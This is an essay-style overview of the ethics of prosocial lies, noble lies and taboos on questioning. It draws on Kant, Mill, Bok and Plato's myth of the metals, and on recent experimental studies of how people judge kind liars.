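# Prosocial lies and taboos on questioning: whether they can be justified, and what they cost open inquiry

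## What prosocial lies and taboos on questioning are

A prosocial lie is a lie told to benefit another person. A taboo on questioning is a norm under which people punish anyone who asks about a subject, researches it or openly doubts the accepted view of it, whatever the answer. People usually defend both by arguing that the truth, or the search for it, would do harm, and that a falsehood or silence prevents this while doing little harm itself. Philosophers have argued over that defence since antiquity. Plato gave the rulers of his ideal city a myth to tell its citizens, while Augustine held that every lie is a sin. Much later, psychologists and economists ran experiments on how people judge kind liars and surveyed professors about the opinions they keep to themselves.

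Prosocial lies and taboos on questioning range from trivial to grave. A dinner guest tells the host that a bad meatloaf was delicious. A government teaches schoolchildren that the nation's founders settled empty land, although the officials who wrote the lesson know that the founders drove other people off it. In some circles, nobody may ask whether torture is ever right, on the grounds that decent people already know the answer and asking might weaken their conviction. The guest and the officials are lying, but the taboo on asking about torture doesn't require anyone to say anything false.

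### Lies and their neighbours

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that the hearer will believe it. Philosophers have no agreed definition, but this one is close to the traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The dinner guest meets all four. The statement doesn't have to be false, and nobody has to believe it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional account the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true.

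The speaker's belief also separates a lie from an honest mistake. A teacher who learned the story of the empty land at school and passes it on in good faith says something false without lying. This distinction matters more for founding myths than for lies about meatloaf, because a generation after a myth starts as a lie, there may be nobody left who knows it is false.

Misleading is harder to classify. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she also went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter: a true statement chosen to plant a false belief. The guest could palter too ("I've never tasted a meatloaf like it"), and so could a textbook author who listed the founders' first harvests and left out who had farmed there before. Some writers, such as the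 philosopher Sissela Bok, count palters as lies because they count any stated message that intentionally deceives. The distinction matters in medicine. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014), which is also the source of the meatloaf example, cites a 2012 study by Iezzoni and colleagues in which over 55 per cent of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts warranted, while a little over 10 per cent told patients outright lies. The distinction is also worth keeping because a person who hears a palter can still ask a follow-up question, and the speaker must then admit the truth, refuse to answer or lie. That protection disappears wherever follow-up questions are themselves an offence.

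Withholding means not sharing what one knows. On the traditional account there are no "lies of omission", because someone who makes no statement cannot lie. Silence can count as a statement, however, if people have agreed on what it means. For example, a Californian court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for failing to raise his hand. Withholding may still deceive if someone stays quiet so that another person will go on believing something false. Often it only leaves the other person ignorant, and not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from being sure that it is Riga.

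An openly declared simplification is even further from lying. A physics teacher who says "this picture of the atom is wrong in the details, but it will get you through the year" has told the class not to take it as exact, and any pupil who wants the rest can ask. The same goes for a parent who tells the founding story as a legend. But a teacher who leaves out the warning, knowing the picture is wrong and wanting the class to take it as exact, is lying.

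The neutral definition of a lie leaves open whether a particular lie is justified. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, instead included a moral condition in his definition. He held that a lie in the strict sense violates the hearer's right to judge freely. On this view, a person who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood does not lie, since the friend would presumably consent, and neither does someone with absolute authority over others who deceives them for the public good. Grotius's definition therefore avoids the question of whether a lie can be justified in nearly every hard case, because it does not count those cases as lies.

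Levine and Schweitzer distinguish prosocial lies from white lies, which concern trivial things and may be selfish, and they reserve the term altruistic lie for a prosocial lie that leaves the liar worse off. A paternalistic lie is a prosocial lie that rests on the liar's own guess about what is good for the person deceived. According to Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine and two co-authors found that well-meant lies can provoke strong resentment, and that people welcome such lies when they agree that being deceived is better for them. A noble lie is a falsehood, such as the lesson about the empty land, that someone spreads to a whole society to keep it orderly, united or well behaved. Nobody can know what each member of so large an audience would have wanted.

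### What a taboo forbids

Banning an act is different from banning discussion of it. The UN Convention Against Torture, as quoted in class notes from Pomona College, allows no exceptional circumstances, including war, to justify torture. But people are still free to ask whether that rule is right, which a taboo on questioning would also forbid. Philosophers do ask, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on torture discusses whether extreme emergencies could justify it.

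Such rules also differ in how much they forbid. Some forbid only asserting a claim, so a speaker may lay out the arguments about torture in a seminar as long as she does not conclude that it is sometimes right. Others forbid even raising the question. *The boundaries of the thinkable* (Tetlock and Oppenheimer, 2008) describes how people who share a cause come to treat certain values as beyond challenge, so that anyone who asks why those values are special looks "dim-witted or ill-intentioned". Under such a rule, even the approved answer can give offence. Henry Shue opened an influential 1978 essay on torture by conceding that there seem to be moral reasons for keeping quiet about it. *Rules for Torture? (2009)*, a commentary, explains the worry that even condemning torture draws attention to it and implies that it is open to moral debate.

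A rule against researching a question may still allow people to discuss it. For example, people might happily argue over dinner about whether torture yields reliable information, but refuse to fund a scholar who wants to study the question.

The most demanding rules forbid even private doubt. The economists Fershtman, Gneezy and Hoffman, in *Taboos and identity*, define a taboo as an "unthinkable" action, one that people are punished for even thinking about. Because nobody can see a thought, in practice the punishment falls on people who confess to one or hesitate too long before answering. Such norms might exist to protect people's belief that certain things are priceless, as they do in a model by Bénabou and Tirole (2011) in *Identity, morals, and taboos*. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2007), in *In defense of dangerous ideas*, accepts this for private life, where decent people do not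 weigh the advantages of selling out a friend; they "don't go there". He thinks the same habit makes far less sense for finding out how the world works or for running a country.

A question is taboo because of how people react to it. Pinker's essay opens with some two dozen questions that he considers dangerous, among them whether police torture of suspects could reduce the damage from terrorism. In *What is a taboo question?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2007) sorted them into claims that seemed obviously true, questions too vague to answer, value judgements, and legitimate scientific questions with one-sided wording. He also remarked that torture was hardly a taboo idea in 1970s Argentina. Pinker replied that the questions were only examples of scholarly questions that had drawn moralistic or illiberal responses. That answer seems right, and it implies that a question is taboo for a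 particular group at a particular time. The penalty for asking can be a prison sentence, which researchers call hard censorship, or being shunned, which they call soft censorship.

A subject can apparently be open to study but awkward to mention. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) asked 470 professors about ten contested conclusions: whether each was true, how reluctant they would be to share their views on it in settings such as a conference, and how much others should discourage scholars from testing it. On all ten, the average reluctance to speak was higher than the average wish to discourage research. For the statement that biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people, the scores were 43 and 9 out of 100. The two scales measure different things, since reluctance reflects fear of colleagues and the other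 score reflects the professors' own wishes.

### Whether a belief is true, and whether anyone may question it

A protected belief is one that a lie or taboo shields from open challenge. It can be true or false. The host is wrong to believe the meatloaf is good, and the children are wrong to believe the land was empty. The belief that torture is never right may well be correct, and a group can shield it just as thoroughly.

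Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether voicing it should be taboo. Holocaust denial shows this clearly because the facts are not in doubt. A friend of Gelman's had approved of a novel's description of denial as "the new heresy". As Gelman understood him, the friend accepted that the deniers were wrong but objected to shunning them, and thought people should simply criticise an obviously false idea as false. Gelman objected that "heresy" now sounds like praise. A person can agree with either of them and still be certain that the Holocaust happened. Someone can also suspect that a claim is true and want it kept quiet for fear of what other people would do with it.

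For each of the ten conclusions, some of the professors were completely certain that it was true and others were completely certain that it was false. Those who thought a conclusion was false were only slightly more inclined to discourage research on it, with correlations between −0.08 and −0.25.

Defenders of a taboo sometimes say that the truth of the protected belief doesn't matter, because the belief is useful. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), replied that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as the opinion. Anyone who defends a taboo this way therefore has to permit debate about whether the belief is useful, which is hard to do without discussing whether it is true. Silence can also undermine a true belief, because avoiding an idea is, in Pinker's view, a tacit admission that it may be correct. If he is right, and Shue is also right to worry about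 raising the subject of torture, then both debating it and refusing to debate it suggest that the matter is open.

### How lies and taboos support each other

Anyone who looks into a useful falsehood may find it out. Good manners protect the guest's compliment, since nobody at the table asks whether he really liked the meatloaf. The story of the empty land is harder to protect, because there are graves, land records, and descendants of the people who lost their homes. A government that wants to keep the story has to discourage historians from looking, then archaeologists, and in time perhaps anyone curious about why the rivers have foreign names. Pinker's explanation for this spread is that ideas connect in roundabout ways, so enforced ignorance about one topic leads to errors about others. Some of the lost inquiry would have done more good than harm, and that part is an epistemic deadweight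 loss.

Taboos produce lies in turn. When someone asks the forbidden question about torture, a group member who is privately unsure can say nothing, which is self-censorship, or say "never", which is a lie. Clark and colleagues note that scholars in this position may misrepresent their views, and may also underestimate how many colleagues share them, since those colleagues are keeping quiet too. The extreme case is a totalitarian state where citizens recite slogans that neither they nor their hearers believe, and the taboo alone sustains the official belief. The philosopher Jennifer Saul has wondered whether these recitations are lies at all, given that everyone knows they are false.

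Such a state lacks common knowledge. In an interview reported in *Steven Pinker wants to hear your ideas* (Pazzanese, 2025), Pinker defines this as the condition in which I know something, you know it, I know that you know it, and so on without end. A taboo can stop a doubt that everybody has from becoming common knowledge. Dictators benefit from this, but others might too. Pinker leans towards open discussion but acknowledges that it can do harm, because a person with a private prejudice may start to act on it once others voice it publicly, and even an unprejudiced employer may discriminate if he now expects his customers to be prejudiced.

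### Three questions for any such practice

To judge whether a particular lie or taboo is right, which these definitions alone can't establish, it helps to ask whether it brings the benefit its defenders claim, whether people could have the same benefit honestly, and who is worse off because of it.

The benefit of a prosocial lie or a taboo is often less certain than it looks. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* observes that false praise pleases immediately while candid criticism helps later, so a guest who will eat at the same table every month has more reason to be candid than one who is about to emigrate. The founding myth benefits citizens only if they would be less united without it, which their being united and believing it doesn't establish. Silence about torture can preserve people's revulsion only while the silence holds. Shue raised this worry himself but answered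 that Pandora's box was already open, and *Rules for Torture?* names Amnesty International's 1975 *Report on Torture* as the most conspicuous opening.

Honest substitutes are easy to find in some cases. The guest can sincerely thank the host for the evening. The government can teach what the founders did, including the admirable parts, or present the old story as a legend. People who fear for the ban on torture can argue for it in public, but it is unclear whether argument would protect the ban as well as silence does, and the answer may differ from one commitment to another.

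Even the kindest lie does some harm. Emma Levine, the co-author of the meatloaf example, distinguishes trust in a person's goodwill, which a truly helpful lie can raise, from trust in their word, which she says any lie lowers. In the meatloaf example, the person harmed is at least the person who benefited. The myth of the empty land comforts the majority but harms the people whose history it erases. One argument Pinker gives for discouraging some inquiry, a position he does not favour, is that people should be especially suspicious of a dangerous idea when the danger falls on someone other than its advocate. A scholar who wants to reopen the question of torture will probably never be tortured, and the officials who want the land story left alone are not descended from the people who were living there.

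## Lies told for the good of the person deceived

In his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Immanuel Kant argued that a kind motive never makes a lie permissible, whoever would benefit. If he was right, there is no point in sorting kind lies into justified and unjustified ones.

### The murderer at the door

Kant was answering the Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant, who had complained of a "German philosopher" who thought it a crime to lie even to a murderer who is chasing your friend and asks whether the friend has taken refuge in your house. Constant thought no society could survive if its members applied the duty of truthfulness so strictly. He argued that every duty corresponds to somebody's right, so people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

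Kant replied that a "right to the truth" makes no sense, because whether a statement is true does not depend on anyone's rights. He held that people owe truthfulness to everyone. He considered only the case in which the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no. A householder who lies does the murderer no injustice, because the murderer has no right to force an answer. But he helps make declarations in general less credible, and contracts and all the rights based on them depend on declarations. So a lie always harms someone, if not a particular person then humanity in general, because it "vitiates the very source of right". Kant also argued that allowing exceptions would destroy the universality that makes the rule a principle.

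Kant also considered a case in which the householder says the friend has gone out, not knowing that the friend has just slipped out unseen. The murderer turns back, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant held the householder responsible for that death. If the householder had said that he believed the friend was inside, neighbours might have seized the murderer while he searched the house, and even if they had not, the householder would have done no wrong.

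Few readers have accepted this conclusion, and it looks even worse when the man at the door is a Nazi officer looking for Jews. The claim about credibility is the easiest to attack, since nobody who hears that the householder misled a murderer will hesitate to sign a contract with him. Kant could answer that he was asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, not predicting the effects of one lie. But if everyone lied only to murderers looking for a victim, contracts would survive. Murderers might then stop believing householders, but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that a murderer who asks at the door presumably thinks the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so the lie would still work even if everyone told it.

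Kant's argument about luck has a different fault, since he blames the liar for an unforeseeable death but excuses the truth-teller from a foreseeable one. Helga Varden, a more sympathetic reader, argues that critics have misread Kant, because he never based the wrong of lying on an injury to the person lied to. Her correction is fair, but Kant's position still leaves the friend upstairs in danger.

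A stronger complaint against liars concerns the act itself. MacIntyre (1994) explains in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* that anyone who asserts something presents it as true, and a liar succeeds only because other people take this for granted. Kant therefore saw a lie as an offence against everyone's reason, including the liar's own. The complaint covers kind lies too, since a guest's praise for a bad meatloaf comforts the host only if the host assumes that guests mean what they say. The guest is therefore taking advantage of other people's honesty. It is harder to see why doing so could never be justified, which is what Kant needed to show.

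### Weighing the consequences

Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, see no reason to rule out kind lies in advance. Mill thought truthfulness one of the most useful habits a society can have, but in *Utilitarianism* he allowed exceptions. The chief one was lying to keep information from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when this would save a person from great and undeserved harm and only a denial would work. He wanted people to recognise such exceptions and define their limits, so that they would not spread.

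In 1784 Samuel Johnson held that one may lie to a murderer, because of a prior obligation not to betray a man to him, but that nobody should deceive an invalid just to keep him calm: "You have no business with consequences; you are to tell the truth." MacIntyre points out that Johnson had just defended truthfulness by its consequences, arguing that the comfort of life depends on people's faith in one another. Johnson could therefore hardly refuse to ask whether a few well-defined exceptions would do any damage.

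When a doctor falsely tells a sick man that he is fine, a full assessment of the lie would include the fear he is spared, the decisions he makes on false information, the chance that he finds out, and whether other patients will believe a doctor who tells them they are fine. The fear is obvious to the doctor, but the other effects are mostly hidden.

In her book *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok tried to correct for that imbalance. She begins with a presumption against lying. Unlike telling the truth, lying needs an excuse, so anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative. If there isn't one, the liar must be able to defend the lie before a public of reasonable people, including people who could be deceived by such lies. Searching one's own conscience is not enough, and neither is asking a colleague, who probably has the same outlook.

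The guest can't ask the host for permission to lie about tonight's meatloaf, but people can discuss ahead of time whether hosts in general would want guests to do this. Bok's test judges kinds of lie in this way. She thought that lying to the murderer would pass. She was much more doubtful about doctors who deceive dying patients, because most patients, when asked, say they would want to know. She also applied the test to lies by officials and scientists.

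### How people judge someone who lied to help them

Psychologists have since run experiments on how people react to kind liars, and the results give some idea of what Bok's public would say. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) reports four sets of studies. The first paired 125 adults online with a partner who saw the result of a coin toss and reported it. If the partner told the truth, the partner got $2 and the participant got nothing, while a lie gave the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. Each participant then chose whether to hand money to the same partner, knowing that it would grow but that the partner could keep all of it. Participants whose partner had lied were more trusting.

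This compares a generous liar with a selfish truth-teller, so it could mean only that people like generosity. In a later study, Levine and Schweitzer varied honesty and generosity separately. Generosity had a large effect on how readily people handed over money, and lying had no effect of its own. In a final, different game, participants had to choose between relying on a partner's word and checking it, and kind lies reduced trust. A person might sensibly lend money to a friend who tells kind lies but not ask him whether a business plan is any good.

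These liars knew what their partners wanted, because everybody would rather have a dollar than nothing. Kind liars outside the laboratory often have to guess. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, reports seven studies of such guesses, which he ran with Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg on 2,260 people. The studies again used a coin, but now the sender of the message had nothing to gain. The sender was in fact a computer, so the researchers were also deceiving the participants. For some participants, the sender's lie earned them two lottery tickets instead of one. For others, it replaced a 50 per cent chance of $1 with a 25 per cent chance of $2.25, or the reverse. People in a pilot study had liked these two gambles equally.

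In the first study, 192 participants rated the sender's moral character out of 7. A sender who lied to get them the extra ticket scored 4.54, against 3.99 for one who told the truth, a difference just short of statistical significance. A sender who lied on a guess scored 3.62, against 4.94 for a truthful one. Lying on a guess drew the same penalty when the choice was between a McDonald's and a Whole Foods gift card, or between a chance of $10 today and a chance of $30 in three months.

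People who were lied to on the basis of a guess about what was good for them doubted that the deceiver meant well, felt that the deceiver had violated their autonomy, and thought the deceiver had misjudged what they wanted. To find out whether the deceiver really had misjudged them, Lupoli and his co-authors first asked 223 people whether they would prefer $10 soon or $30 later. Those who got their outcome through a lie rated their satisfaction at 4.65, against 5.49 for those who got it honestly. The gap was about the same whether or not they had received what they said they preferred.

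Explaining the lie afterwards did not help much. In a study of 528 people, some senders attached a note saying they were just trying to get the receiver the outcome they thought the receiver would want. The note raised the liars' moral rating from 4.31 to 4.74, but it did not reduce their punishment. Receivers could take up to $10 from the sender's possible bonus, and they took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. All these receivers learned of the lie within minutes, so the studies measure resentment after discovery. An undiscovered lie causes no such resentment, and the studies don't show whether it benefits the person deceived.

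Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, studied why people approve of particular lies but still praise honesty as a rule. They asked 199 people about an employee who is about to give an important presentation in an ill-fitting suit and asks a colleague how it looks. When the employee had no other suit, 55 per cent thought it most ethical to say the suit was fine. When the employee could change, 78 per cent thought it most ethical to tell the truth. Although people's judgements depended on whether there was another suit, only 29 per cent of participants who did not know whether there was one chose asking first, while 58 per cent chose telling the truth straight away and 13 per cent chose lying.

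The proposed explanation is that people worry most about harmful lies. A colleague who always tells the truth will sometimes hurt people needlessly, but will never tell someone that a bad suit looks good when they could still change into a better one before a presentation. A colleague who first checks what effect honesty would have might tell that lie. In a second study, with 240 people, participants relied more on the advice of someone who had reported a coin toss truthfully without checking whom it would help than on the advice of someone who had checked. They also rated the person who hadn't checked slightly more moral, 4.37 against 4.06. The preference weakened when participants could be certain that checking would not lead to a harmful lie, which is consistent with the explanation.

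Cantarero and Białek (2025), in *Selective (dis)honesty*, tested a situation closer to everyday kindness. They had 296 people read about two cooks who had each made a bad dish: Kate, who takes criticism well, and Amy, who takes it badly. Four characters gave the cooks feedback, and participants rated each character out of 7.

| What the character did | Moral character | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
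| Praised both dishes | 5.21 | 3.70 |
| Told Kate the truth and praised Amy's dish | 5.06 | 4.19 |
| Told both the truth | 4.77 | 5.53 |
| Praised Kate's dish and told Amy the truth | 3.73 | 3.38 |

The flatterer's moral advantage is less impressive than it looks, because the moral score partly measures gentleness. It averaged four scales, including one from merciless to empathetic and one from violent to peaceful. On the scale for how good the character was, the flatterer (4.91) and the truth-teller (5.00) were rated about the same.

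In a second study, Cantarero and Białek asked people to choose one of the four to judge a dish. For their own dish, 59 per cent chose the truth-teller. For the dish of a stranger who takes failure badly, 52 per cent still did, but 41 per cent chose either the flatterer or the character who praised only Amy, compared with 22 per cent when they knew nothing about the stranger. The choices were hypothetical and concerned a single kitchen, but the pattern, in which people admire kindness in a liar but most would still rather hear from someone honest, resembles what Jensen and colleagues found.

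### Why a liar's judgement is a poor guide

People who lie based on a guess about what is best for someone else seem to mean well. In a pilot study by Lupoli and his co-authors, 148 people played the sender, and the 44 who lied tended to agree that they had picked the message they thought best for the receiver. But there are several reasons to expect such guesses to go wrong.

People who deliver bad news expect it to hurt more than it does. *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, a research review by Le and Chopik, describes studies by Levine and Cohen in which people who had to be honest found it more pleasant, and better for their relationships, than they had predicted. Someone who expects the truth to hurt more than it would will also overestimate how much a lie spares the other person.

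Liars also have interests of their own. A husband who tells his wife that she doesn't look fat in a dress spares her feelings, but, as Levine and Schweitzer note, he also avoids a long conversation about diet and exercise. Even if he is sincere, he may find it hard to tell whether he is answering out of kindness or convenience. Jensen and colleagues add that even someone who starts out wanting to help may look into the consequences and find a selfish lie too tempting to resist.

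People can overlook someone's need for the truth when that person is sensitive to criticism. Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues (2022) found in *I Like the Food You Made!*, an earlier study of 455 people, that participants were most eager to give false praise to a stranger who cared about cooking and was very sensitive to criticism. Criticism could hurt that stranger's feelings, but a person who cares about cooking also has the most to gain from learning what went wrong.

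A successful lie also keeps the liar from finding out if it was a mistake. People correct most of their wrong guesses about others because somebody objects. The cook who believes the praise cannot object that she would have preferred criticism, so the flatterer sees that she is happy and concludes that the lie worked. Under Bok's test, people who know that they could be deceived in the same way can object before the lie is told.

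### Consent, triviality and whether the truth is any use

Consent does the most to remove the guesswork. Players of a bluffing game agree to be lied to when they sit down to play, and no sensible player feels betrayed at the end. Outside games, people rarely agree so clearly, and liars rely on what the other person would presumably have agreed to. In one of Lupoli's studies, 388 people imagined a friend who recommends the salad as her favourite dish when she actually prefers the double cheeseburger. If they had told her they wanted to lose weight, she and similar liars in two other stories averaged 4.54 for moral character, compared with 3.99 if they hadn't. Even then, the friend knew only their goal, and they had never told her she could lie to help them reach it.

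A person can also give others general permission to lie to them. *White Lies*, a post by Chris on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks readers who refuse to lie to accept at least that other people may lie to them about some matters. His example is a woman who invents a reason for turning down a date because some men react badly to a plain no. A man who accepts this has consented in advance to such lies, without knowing when he will be told one. This permission is reasonable, but it covers only people who have given it, and not matters on which they would badly want the facts.

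A lie about something trivial does less damage if the liar has guessed wrong about what is good for the other person. But triviality is not a reason to lie, and small lies stop being trivial when they are repeated. A nurse who commented on the post tells embarrassed intensive-care patients that she doesn't mind cleaning up after them, even at four in the morning when she is hungry and does mind. What the patients believe about her mood matters much less than whether they call again when something is wrong. Other commenters suggested that she could honestly tell patients that caring for them is her duty and that it is important they speak up. She doubted whether patients who are drugged or short of breath could follow anything complicated. But she also thought that praising a friend's awful haircut doesn't help the friend get a better one next time.

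People's judgements seem to depend most on whether the hearer can use the truth. Jensen and colleagues report an earlier study by Levine in which 67 per cent of people judged lying more ethical than honesty when the truth would hurt immediately and have no later use. When the truth would hurt but be useful, 89 per cent favoured honesty, as did 81 per cent when it would neither hurt nor help. The weakness of this criterion is that the speaker has to predict whether the truth will be useful. An employee who learns just before a presentation that their suit looks bad can't change in time, but can buy a better one before the next presentation.

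### The dying patient, dementia and the teenager

Doctors who soften a terminal prognosis usually fear that the truth will cause distress or take away hope. According to Le and Chopik, little research shows that the truth harms patients, and the limited research on telling them points to more trust and better relations among patients, relatives and staff. Dying patients may also need the truth to decide whether to refuse a treatment, write a will or see a brother. Johnson's rule therefore does better here than Mill's exception, at least as a starting point. A doctor can ask how much the patient wants to know, and a patient who answers "not much" has consented to silence but not to a falsehood. Chicago Booth describes an oncologist who sugarcoats a prognosis without knowing the patient's wishes, and counts this as a guess unless the patient had asked for bad news to be softened. Le and Chopik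 report that North American patients want honesty so that they can decide for themselves, while patients and physicians in China prefer relatives to take a leading part. These differences are a reason to ask each patient, since a national average may not match what that patient wants.

Dementia can make the truth useless to the person who hears it. Suppose a widow asks every afternoon when her husband is coming home. If she is told that he died, she hears the news as if for the first time, and by the next afternoon she has forgotten and has to hear it again. Some carers go along with such beliefs or change the subject, and consider this permissible or even good. Le and Chopik cite some evidence that it reduces symptoms and the use of restraints, though they want more research before anyone concludes that it does more good than harm. The case for lying to this widow is strong, especially if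 asking her about her husband doesn't distract her. It is weaker for someone in the early stages, who can still make plans and could say now what she would like carers to tell her later. It is weaker still when the lie mainly makes the carer's shift easier, because a patient who forgets every lie can't hold anyone to account for that.

*White Lies* describes a gay teenager who depends on homophobic parents and might end up on the street if they found out. Chris thinks the teenager should probably lie when they ask him directly, and should come out once he no longer needs their money. None of the tests above justifies this lie, because his parents haven't consented, the matter isn't trivial, and they could use the truth to throw him out. But he lies to protect himself from them, not for their good, so his case is closer to the householder's. Constant's principle fits it well, since the parents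 have no right to a truth that they would use to do harm.

Refusing to answer is a poor alternative to lying, because a refusal keeps a secret only if the person would refuse whatever the answer was. If a son suddenly declines to discuss his love life, his parents can infer the answer. Transplant doctors do refuse consistently, according to another commenter on the post. If a sibling has privately declined to give a kidney, the doctors tell the patient only that no suitable donor is available, and if pressed, that they never release a potential donor's medical information.

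His lie ought to pass Bok's test, and it presumably would with most readers of her book as judges. But his parents' neighbours might tell him to confess. Bok could reply that the judges must be reasonable people and that prejudice disqualifies the neighbours. Someone then has to decide who counts as reasonable, and that will often be the person who wants to lie.

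## Myths told to a whole society

Rulers who want to deceive a whole city cannot ask each citizen whether he would mind, and they may have the power to silence anyone who objects. Plato knew this but still recommended such a lie in the *Republic*. In it, his teacher Socrates designs an ideal city with three classes: rulers, soldiers who help them, and the farmers and craftsmen who provide for everyone. Socrates then asks how the founders might persuade the city of "one noble lie".

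### The myth of the metals

Socrates hesitates before telling the story, and after the first half his companion Glaucon agrees that he had reason to be bashful. The citizens are to believe that their childhood and education were a dream, and that in reality the earth was forming them and their weapons underground before giving birth to them. They should therefore defend the land as their mother and treat each other as brothers. But they are also to believe that the god who made them put gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen.

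Children usually have the same metal as their parents, but the rulers' first duty is to look out for exceptions. If a ruler's son has iron or brass in him, they must send him down to the farmers or craftsmen without pity, and if a farmer's son has gold, they must promote him. The rulers are to cite an oracle that the city will fall when a man of iron or brass governs it.

Socrates expects the story to make people care more for the city and for one another. It also gives the rulers a reason to accept poverty. They may not own land or touch gold and silver, because they already have the divine kind in their souls. Socrates fears that armed men with property would become the citizens' masters, like sheepdogs that attack the flock.

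Socrates hopes to convince even the rulers of the story. Glaucon thinks this is impossible for the first generation, who would remember their real childhoods, but possible for their sons and later generations, and Socrates is content with that. These descendants would believe the story and so would not be lying when they told it, but none of them could judge when the city had stopped needing it.

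This is hard to reconcile with what Socrates and Glaucon agreed a few lines earlier, that it is an evil to be deceived about the truth and that the city should choose rulers whom nobody can deceive. Kenyon Review's *What Is a Noble Lie?* (2007) points to Plato's earlier distinction between a "true lie", which leaves ignorance in the soul, and a lie merely in words, which need not harm the soul and might even improve it. But it also argues that a true philosopher, who loves truth, could never believe the myth. On that reading, Socrates and his friends stay outside the city and control what its people, including its rulers, believe.

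### Popper, Strauss and the sympathetic readers

Karl Popper, a philosopher in exile during the Second World War, read Plato's myth as propaganda in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and called it a myth of blood and soil. According to Lindsay's *truth or consequences?*, Popper saw it as akin to the Nazis' justification for rule by a master race. The political theorist John Hallowell, Lindsay reports, found nearly the opposite message in it, that all people share a common humanity but differ in their gifts, and that merit alone should decide their place.

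The *Republic* gives Hallowell some support. A ruler's son could be sent to work on a farm, which would not happen under a racial myth, although Aristotle objected that moving children between classes would not be easy. The rulers are also forbidden to own houses, which would be unusual for a master race. But the rulers alone decide who has which metal, and a farmer classed as brass cannot contest it. So Popper's comparison is wrong about heredity but fair about power, because the myth would present the rulers' opinion of a child as a god's decision.

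Socrates wants the citizens to believe the story rather than enjoy it as a legend. It therefore doesn't matter here that the Greek word *pseudos* also covers fiction, which is why some classicists, including Francis Cornford, thought "noble lie" a mistranslation.

The political philosopher Leo Strauss asked in *The City and Man* (1964) whether any state can do without such stories. A state needs its citizens to believe that its land is rightfully theirs, although earlier generations probably seized it, and that citizenship depends on more than where a person happened to be born. Plato's myth provides both beliefs. In it, the citizens grew out of the soil, so they took the land from nobody, and they are brothers, so more than chance unites them.

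Strauss left this question open, and at least one state has since given up part of its founding story. In 1992 the High Court of Australia, in the *Mabo* case, rejected the legal fiction that the land had belonged to nobody when the British took it. Australians continued to regard their state as legitimate. However, the court did not question British sovereignty, which the story had helped the state to get.

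### The Berlin prize question of 1780

In the eighteenth century, Frederick II of Prussia had the Berlin Academy hold a public essay contest on whether people benefit from being deceived. *Do the People Benefit from Being Deceived?* (Décultot, 2023) traces the contest to a letter of November 1769, in which Frederick asked Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, the French mathematician who had co-edited the *Encyclopédie*, whether ordinary people could do without fables in religion. Frederick thought not, because a few wise academics could never reach the mass of people in a large state. D'Alembert replied that one should always teach people the truth and that deceiving them never brings any real advantage. He suggested that the Academy offer a prize for the best essay on the question.

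Nothing came of this until 1777, when the Academy's philosophers announced a prize question about "primitive & substantial force" so obscure that d'Alembert told the king it exposed them to ridicule. He proposed asking instead whether it can be useful to deceive the people. The French Academy had never dared to ask this, he said, because two theologians from the Sorbonne had to approve its prize essays. Frederick imposed the question on his reluctant academicians, who reworded it to ask whether it is useful for the people to be deceived, either by being led into new errors or by being kept in existing ones. Lim (2017), in *Frederick the Great and Jean le Rond d'Alembert on Philosophy*, argues that d'Alembert was the driving force and was pressing the king to renounce deceit, which counts against reading the contest as Frederick advertising his enlightenment.

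The Academy's questions usually drew about a dozen entries, according to Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests*, but this one drew 42. Twelve were late, broke the rules, were withdrawn or were earlier versions of other entries, which left 30. Frederick had also ordered the Academy to exclude any essay that attacked a government. A week before the award, the philosophers decided to split the medal, worth 50 ducats, between an essay that answered yes and one that answered no. The equal split therefore doesn't show that the judges found the two sides equally strong.

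Rudolf Zacharias Becker won the half of the prize awarded for answering no. By "the people" he meant everyone who did not study, which included much of the nobility. He argued that all human beings, whatever their class, have a natural drive to improve their situation, and that false beliefs hinder them. In his view, a state draws its strength from its members, so a government that deceives them weakens itself. He thought only a bad government gains from deception, because it has to hide how much it takes from its subjects. Becker concluded that the press should be entirely free, since an educated nation would despise bad writing without a censor's help.

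His strongest point is about motives. Anyone who says the people need an illusion should have to explain why the illusion so often suits the people in charge. The rest of his argument shows at most that false beliefs usually do harm, and a defender of noble lies needs only one exception.

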